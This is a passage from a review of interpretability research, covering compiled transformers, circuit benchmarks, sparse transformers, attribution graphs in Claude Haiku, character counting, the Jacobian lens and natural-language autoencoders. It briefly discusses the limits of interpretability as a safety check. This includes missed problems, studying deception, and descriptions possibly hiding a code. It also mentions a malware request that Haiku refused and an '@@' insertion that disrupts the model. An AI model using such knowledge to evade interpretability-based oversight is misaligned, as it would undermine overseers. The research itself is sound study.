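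| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one | The transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, and none belongs to a particular game |
| Compare activity with the picture | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | They had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
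| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences between regions | Other influences, including an obvious one in Pitfall |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes instructions |

Most of these measurements were accurate. The mistakes came from treating a measurement as an explanation, for example by calling a transistor "the Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game needed it. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they remove a neuron, look for inputs that activate it, or reduce a model's activations to a list of patterns.

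Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation. This supports the common practice of studying a network on one narrow task. The processor may also be an unusually hard case, because a game's rules are in its software rather than the chip's wiring, whereas a network's weights contain what it has learned. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, add that single neurons can reveal an algorithm if activity uses energy and cannot be negative, because the arrangement that uses the least energy then often gives each variable its own neuron. They write mainly about brains, but ReLU activations cannot be negative either.

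### Programs compiled into weights

A closer test would use a transformer that runs a known program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) made this possible with RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a list with one entry for each token. A program can change each entry separately, as a feedforward layer does, or combine entries from different positions, as an attention head does. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, "aggregate" averages the values there, and "selector_width" counts the marked positions.

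Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. This two-line program counts how often each token occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

Tracr turns it into one attention head and one feedforward layer. The head gives each pair of positions a score of 1 if their tokens match and 0 if they don't. It multiplies the scores by 100 before converting them into proportions, so that positions without a match get practically nothing and the matching ones share the attention equally. Tracr also puts a marker at the start of the text, which the head always attends to. If w tokens match, the marker's share is 1/(w + 1). The marker holds the value 1 and all other positions hold 0, so the head's output is

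```
x = 1/(w + 1)
```

The feedforward layer then has to compute w = 1/x − 1. ReLU neurons cannot divide, but the compiler works out in advance which values of x can occur. It builds a lookup table in which each value of x has its own small range and its own answer. With letters as tokens, the word "hello" gives:

| Token | Matching tokens | Output of the head | Output of the feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
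| h | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A researcher can hand these weights to an interpretability method and compare its answer with the source code.

A network trained on a task may learn a different algorithm from the one a person wrote for it. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers with as many layers and heads as the programs required. The best networks got more than 99.5% of answers right on seven of the tasks. The trained network's attention looked like the program's on the counting task with a start marker, but not on most of the others. For sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs did just as well. It had apparently learned to count how often each token occurred and work out the order from the counts.

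Lindner and colleagues warn that a test on compiled networks is only "a minimum bar". Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so these networks have no superposition and are unusually easy to read. The researchers tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network still got almost every answer right, but it stored each token's target position differently. The original used a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed one apparently used a single number. The source code therefore no longer described the network exactly, so the researchers had no known answer to test tools against.

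### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made networks more realistic without losing the known answer. They start with a program and train an ordinary transformer to match it under interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another. In an earlier version of this training, parts of the network with no role in the program could still affect the output. They therefore also swap the activations of those parts and penalise the network if its answer changes. They trained their 16 main networks until each network passed every swap of both kinds on inputs held back from training.

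For 85 of the 86 networks in the full collection, the known program comes from Tracr. The last uses a simplified version of the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, a slow method that tries deleting connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on ordinary networks had not settled which was better. A fast method that estimates each connection's importance from a single gradient did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps came close to ACDC.

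InterpBench networks have weights much like those of ordinary trained networks, but each performs a single task, so there is little pressure towards superposition. The training also forces each step of the program into a component the researchers chose. Ordinary training does not do this, so a method may do well on InterpBench and still work poorly when a step is spread over many components.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) moved the comparison to ordinary language models, with four tasks and five models. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it preserves at different sizes. The best methods either estimated the importance of components from gradients or learned which ones to keep. A separate part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable that the task requires. Distributed alignment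 search, which learns a rotation of the activations, did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because researchers specify the variable to look for, which also means it cannot discover a variable that nobody has thought of.

A public competition on the same benchmark later in 2025 produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped. Non-linear translations were much better than earlier methods at locating variables, but this gain needs careful checking because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can find any algorithm in almost any network.

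Most known-answer tests of dictionaries use artificial data. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model for such a test and trained it on children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active for any token. This restriction made the neurons much more readable. Given only a neuron's description, a judge was right 87% of the time about whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

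Korznikov and colleagues then treated these neurons as the right answer and trained two kinds of dictionary on the middle layer. They gave both dictionaries the correct numbers of total and active items, which researchers never know for a real model.

| Method | Reconstruction error (0 is perfect) | Match with the true output directions (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
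| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

In a space of this size, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24 in the last column. The sparse autoencoder scored higher, so it found some real structure, but most of its items pointed well away from any true direction even though it reconstructed the activations closely. The transcoder did better, probably because it is trained to imitate the layer's computation.

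A transcoder that covers several layers can hide intermediate steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a test on a toy network that computes logical functions by a known sequence of steps. The transcoder can replace a chain in which A leads to B and B leads to C with two direct links, from A to B and from A to C. Its outputs still match the network's, but the circuit no longer shows that A leads to C through B.

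### From weights back to programs

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to recover programs from the transformer weights that a compiler had produced from them. Compiled networks are the easiest case because a short program certainly exists. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues instead trained transformers under restrictions that make them convertible into RASP-like programs after training. Neither approach recovers the program of an ordinary transformer.

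Large language models now allow a more direct attempt. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) starts from a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra can read and edit the raw weights of small networks. For instance, it could name the game a network had learned to play, and it raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights. Ahmed asked whether such a model follows the computation or recognises familiar kinds of network.

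Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave the weights as plain text to Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools. Claude correctly identified one network's training data as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. It had noticed a real pattern in the last layer that separates the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the four that belonged together, but it assigned class names from the standard order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and as its best guess for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled.

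Claude was therefore good at local arithmetic but filled in the meaning from memory. Most conditions had only one run, and Ahmed did not test GPT-6 Astra or weight editing, so these results do not refute the earlier report. Ahmed also describes the Weight Oracles project, in which researchers trained language models to read weights and let them use ordinary code for some calculations. These models predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, but predicting outputs is different from writing a shorter program that a person can follow.

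### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Networks with random weights are another test case with a known answer, because they have learned nothing. A method meant to reveal what a network has learned should find much less in them than in trained networks. In January 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported that common scores for sparse autoencoders often fail this test.

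The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and each description was scored on how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature. The scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models, though the random versions of the smallest model scored somewhat worse. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced every token with fresh noise each time it appeared.

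The control suggests an explanation. A random network scrambles the word "Monday" in much the same way each time it appears. A dictionary can therefore include an item for that scrambled pattern, and the label "the word Monday" will predict very well when the item is active. But the label describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Trained and random models did differ in one respect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer. The features of trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if the same method scores much lower on a random network. The researchers recommend making that comparison routinely. In earlier work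 on chess-playing models, dictionaries did much better on trained networks than on random ones, so the problem may be worse for language, where single words already carry so much meaning.

### Training a network with few connections

Explanations of ordinary networks are hard to check, which is one reason to train networks that need less explaining. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

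Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the great advantage of this approach is that we can be certain the network has no interference weights, the useless connections that superposition creates.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the network stayed at its average value. In Python, a piece of text can start with a single or a double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. The circuit for this task works as follows:

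1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to quotation marks. One is positive for both kinds. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes a double mark the more likely next token, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

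The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. The circuits for the other tasks were usually bigger, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes. On average across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model with the same loss.

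A circuit for lists gave stronger evidence because it predicted mistakes. Python lists use square brackets and can contain other lists, so a model must work out whether to close one bracket or two. The sparse model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so the model should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. As predicted, the complete model closed too few brackets on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close two brackets when only one was open. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists.

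Sparse models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger sparse models have smaller circuits and better predictions, but nobody has kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this limit as a challenge.

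### Checking the sparse circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks, but the method for extracting circuits could produce convincing explanations that were wrong.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with "she", and a similar sentence about a boy with "he". A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough to do this. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "when" for girls and "is" for boys. The extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The model had never learned this task, so the method must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

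Another task used two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one boy and one girl. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. Many of the circuits did this, so they failed when both names were male or both were female. The original model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been using the first name.

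Drori usually set the discarded parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori also stresses that the problem lies in how researchers extract circuits and may not affect sparse training. One reader suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded parts to switch back on, the same safeguard that Bushnaq and colleagues use when they decompose weights.

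In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand single weights without extracting circuits. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

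| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and the share of weights with a short rule that passes rises to about a quarter among those with the largest effects. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no such rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

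### Whether a simplified model explains an ordinary one

Fully understanding a sparse model would explain a dense model only if the two worked in the same way, and equal performance doesn't guarantee that. For example, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that both add numbers correctly. The bracket mistake that sparse and dense models share is better evidence of a shared method, but it comes from a single task.

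Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and sparse models with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other. They trained a sparse model and its bridges together so that a run could start in one model, switch at any layer and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. They then found where the sparse model stores the type of quotation mark, changed the value from double to single, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

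These two experiments show that the dense model stores information that the sparse model helps to locate, but not that the dense model computes it in the same steps as the sparse model. Researchers could test this by carrying over changes at every step of a sparse circuit to the dense model and comparing the results with the circuit's predictions.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and trained a small dense layer to imitate their sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. This shows how a dense network could hide a simple computation, but the researchers had put it there themselves. It is still unknown whether ordinary training also produces a compressed version of something simpler.

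Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain a leading model completely with their method. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and to look for patterns that recur in larger models. They also suggest building a sparse counterpart for only one kind of behaviour in a leading model, such as deception. This would take far fewer resources and could still help judge whether the model is safe.

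## Tracing computations in production language models

Researchers have also traced computations in ordinary language models, one task at a time. The best-known early example is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to".

### The circuit for Anna and Tom

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together they find the name that occurs twice and copy the other one.

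| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "Tom", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "Tom" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output |
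| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the copied name |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signals between particular heads with signals from sentences about other people, and noted where this changed the answer. To test the finished circuit, they held the rest of the model at its average activations. The full model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average. With the circuit alone, the gap was about 3.1 points, or 87% as large.

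However, the circuit was incomplete. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's lead by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over. A search for especially damaging removals also found some that affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

It was also unclear why some attention heads lower the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explained one of them. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score, which makes the model less overconfident in general.

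In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice, so that looking for the repeated name should fail. They report that the circuit still worked, using the same heads with some additional connections. The original algorithm therefore described well how the heads process the sentences Wang and colleagues had studied, but it did not cover everything the same heads can do.

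### How to build an attribution graph

Tracing that circuit in a small model took a lot of manual work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a faster method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one output and their effects on one another. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time.

The method starts by replacing the model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates them with readable features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

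On a set of fairly uncertain predictions, the replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore add error terms for each prompt to restore the original model's exact output. These terms would restore the output however bad the features were, so the match does not show that the features are right.

Next, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, so that each head takes information from the same positions, in the same proportions, as in the original run. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication:

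```
effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)
input to t       = sum of the effects of all earlier items
```

Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that makes the model output "Austin". A feature for outputting a capital has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 to the same "Austin" feature, and an error term contributes −0.5. The input to the "Austin" feature is then (2 × 1.5) + (1 × 2) − 0.5 = 4.5.

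Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the effects on each item, ignoring signs, so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

```
B = A + A² + A³ + ...
```

A path from "Dallas" to "Texas" with a share of 0.6, then from "Texas" to "Austin" with a share of 0.5, contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Keeping only the items that most influence the output typically removes nine-tenths of all items and cuts about 20% from the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections often remain. A researcher then manually groups items with similar roles and draws a simplified diagram.

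The graph describes the replacement model, so explanations of the original model based on it are still hypotheses. To test them, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change but got worse in later layers. Some of the agreement between predicted and observed changes in features follows automatically from how researchers intervene, so effects on the model's output are the most important evidence.

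### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model produced "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they ran the following tests:

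| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland. The last test is the most convincing because it changes only the intermediate step and produces the answer the two-step account predicts. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

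In the other case, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line leading up to "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at any other position. The features also influenced the words in between, including "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. One attempt to insert "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so those features seem to represent the word's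 meaning as well as its sound.

This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a final word in advance and writes towards it. It may not always do so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though the transcoder may have missed some. The same method revealed how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, which was also not what people expected.

### What the graphs leave out

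Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. They say that even in these cases, their explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Freezing attention causes one of the largest gaps, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but omits the main step, in which an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku chooses 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph does not show how it identified the right option.

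In July 2025, a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. This fills part of the gap, but many feature pairs can contribute to a single pattern.

Error terms can also hide the important step. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software. At the scrambled words, nearly everything in the graph was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

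The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

An experienced researcher can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, but checking it takes longer, and the result covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature shared by twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found none, because the dictionary had divided the idea into narrower features. A researcher who compares graphs may therefore miss that two prompts use the same mechanism.

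Lindsey and colleagues say that if the method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only slight evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### How Haiku keeps track of line length

Some documents, such as old emails, start a new line whenever the next word would make the current line exceed a fixed width. To predict these line breaks, a language model has to count characters, although its input tokens contain no information about their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Haiku does this, describing a data structure and most of an algorithm that uses it.

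They took ordinary prose and broke it into lines of at most 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku reliably predicted where the breaks would come. In one example the width was 50, the current line had 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum". With a space and a full stop it needed 10 characters, but only 8 remained, so Haiku predicted a line break:

```
remaining = width - count          50 - 42 = 8
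break if remaining < length        8 < 10
```

When the researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with nearby counts close together. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. A linear formula also predicts the count very well from the activations (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but this fit is misleading because it suggests that the model stores the count along a single direction, with larger values for larger counts.

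Haiku's dictionary describes the same curve with ten features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, so their relative strengths give a more precise position than either feature alone. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways, with some splitting. This is evidence that larger dictionaries do not always break a curve into ever more pieces.

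A curve is useful because attention heads can rotate it. An attention head decides where to look by multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, this would give count × width, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of a line. Points on a circle behave differently. Suppose each character turns the point by an angle θ and the head adds a rotation of 5 characters. The match between count and width is then

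```
match = cos(θ × (count + 5 - width))
```

This is highest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the width. A single circle gives a broad peak, but adding a second circle that turns faster makes it sharper. The following illustration uses 2 degrees per character for one circle and 10 for the other:

| Characters remaining | One circle | Average of both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
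| 10 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 23 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The match rises again at 41 because the faster circle has made a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in Haiku and showed that they occur when many positions have to share a few dimensions. Attention gives the most weight to the strongest matches, so the smaller rebounds do little harm. Waves of the kind that small networks use for clock addition describe Haiku's curve nearly as well as the best possible directions do, although the curve is not exactly a set of circles.

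Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at their line breaks. As the current line fills up, certain heads attend more strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the line is about to end. One head's output cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different rotations to distinguish all the relevant distances.

In later layers, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The researchers placed such a boundary in a three-dimensional summary of the activations. In 91% of comparisons, the boundary ranked a position that should have a line break above one that should not.

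Several attention heads together compute the character count. Those in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average token length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 0.97.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions that represent the character count worsens Haiku's predictions mainly where a line break comes next. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for other counts changes whether Haiku breaks the line.

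The researchers also used the mechanism to find a new way to cause errors in Haiku. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where a line's length may need to be counted from that point. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly came from code.

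Gurnee and colleagues still do not know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of several tokens. Before using features, they tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions, but failed because they were looking for the wrong variables. They learned what to look for from the features, but had to recognise the simpler curve themselves.

The same design does not appear in every counting task. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied four other counting tasks in open Gemma and Qwen models. They found similar curves for quantities that a model can read from individual tokens, but more complicated or incoherent patterns when it had to combine information from different positions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line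 breaks.

### Reading what a model could say

Working out a mechanism in this much detail is slow, but researchers can often learn what information a model is using without learning how the model computes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. The lens turns the activations at one layer and position into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

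To build it, the researchers measure how a small change in an activation affects the model's final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over positions in a thousand texts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then apply the model's usual last step, a table U that converts final activations into a score for every token:

```
J     = average of (change in final activations / change in this layer)
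words = softmax(U × norm(J × h))
```

Here h is the list of activations, "norm" rescales it, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. Averaging separates a general tendency from the effect in one text. Suppose a small change raises the score of "orange" by 0.2 in every text, and raises the score of "Tuesday" by 20 in only one text out of a thousand. The average increase is 0.2 for "orange" and 0.02 for "Tuesday".

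An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the last step directly. Its readouts are useful in late layers but hard to read in earlier ones, where the model represents information differently. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate results. The Jacobian lens shows more of these intermediate results, though its readouts are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

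In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked high in the readout. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", Sonnet answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the copied text.

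The paper compares these representations to a global workspace, a system proposed in neuroscience. The workspace has limited capacity and makes selected information available to many processes in the brain, so that a person can report it and reason with it. More concretely, the paper claims that a small part of a model's activations has a special role in reports and reasoning. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

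To test this for reports, the researchers split the representation of each concept into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for the same part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with a change of equal size. A model with the first part suppressed can still write fluently but has difficulty with more complex reasoning.

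Findings about the workspace depend on how accurately the lens locates it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, distinguishes the model's actual cognitive space from the space the lens measures, which is meant to approximate it. The basic lens, for example, has directions only for single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express.

A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using it. When Sonnet continued a passage where the next word should be an adjective, it chose one, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, although the model used the information in both cases.

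In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens. The original lens averages over all positions equally, which lets some very noisy ones distort the result. The new lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate J for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses a better way of tracing effects backwards through the model and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

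This kind of readout resembles a debugger, which shows programmers the contents of a program's memory while it runs. A debugger can show that the program has stored 9, and changing that value can show that later steps depend on it, but neither reveals that the program got 9 by squaring 3. When the researchers asked Sonnet to count the characters in each line of a text, the readout for a 40-character line included "forty". Explaining how Haiku arrives at such a number required identifying the curve, the rotations and the cooperating heads.

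### Translating activations into sentences

A list of single words is also a limited way to describe a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in paragraphs. One model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into text, and another, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that text alone.

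Researchers cannot check directly whether a description is accurate, because they do not know what the activations represent. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, they treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small reconstruction error:

```
activations h → text → reconstruction h'
error = |h - h'|²
```

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries of texts. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. The fully trained pairs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from about 30% to 40% after this first step.

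The descriptions might still contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also repeated the rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference to Opus's activations made it write about "a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense, but the experiment shows that the descriptions can capture something that affects the output.

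The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. False claims about the input remained common throughout training. A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it suggests the right subject, so training does not reliably remove it.

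Researchers can check the verbaliser's claims about the input by reading the input, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model is inferring or intending, which could have a different error rate. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can produce a plausible story whether or not the activations support it.

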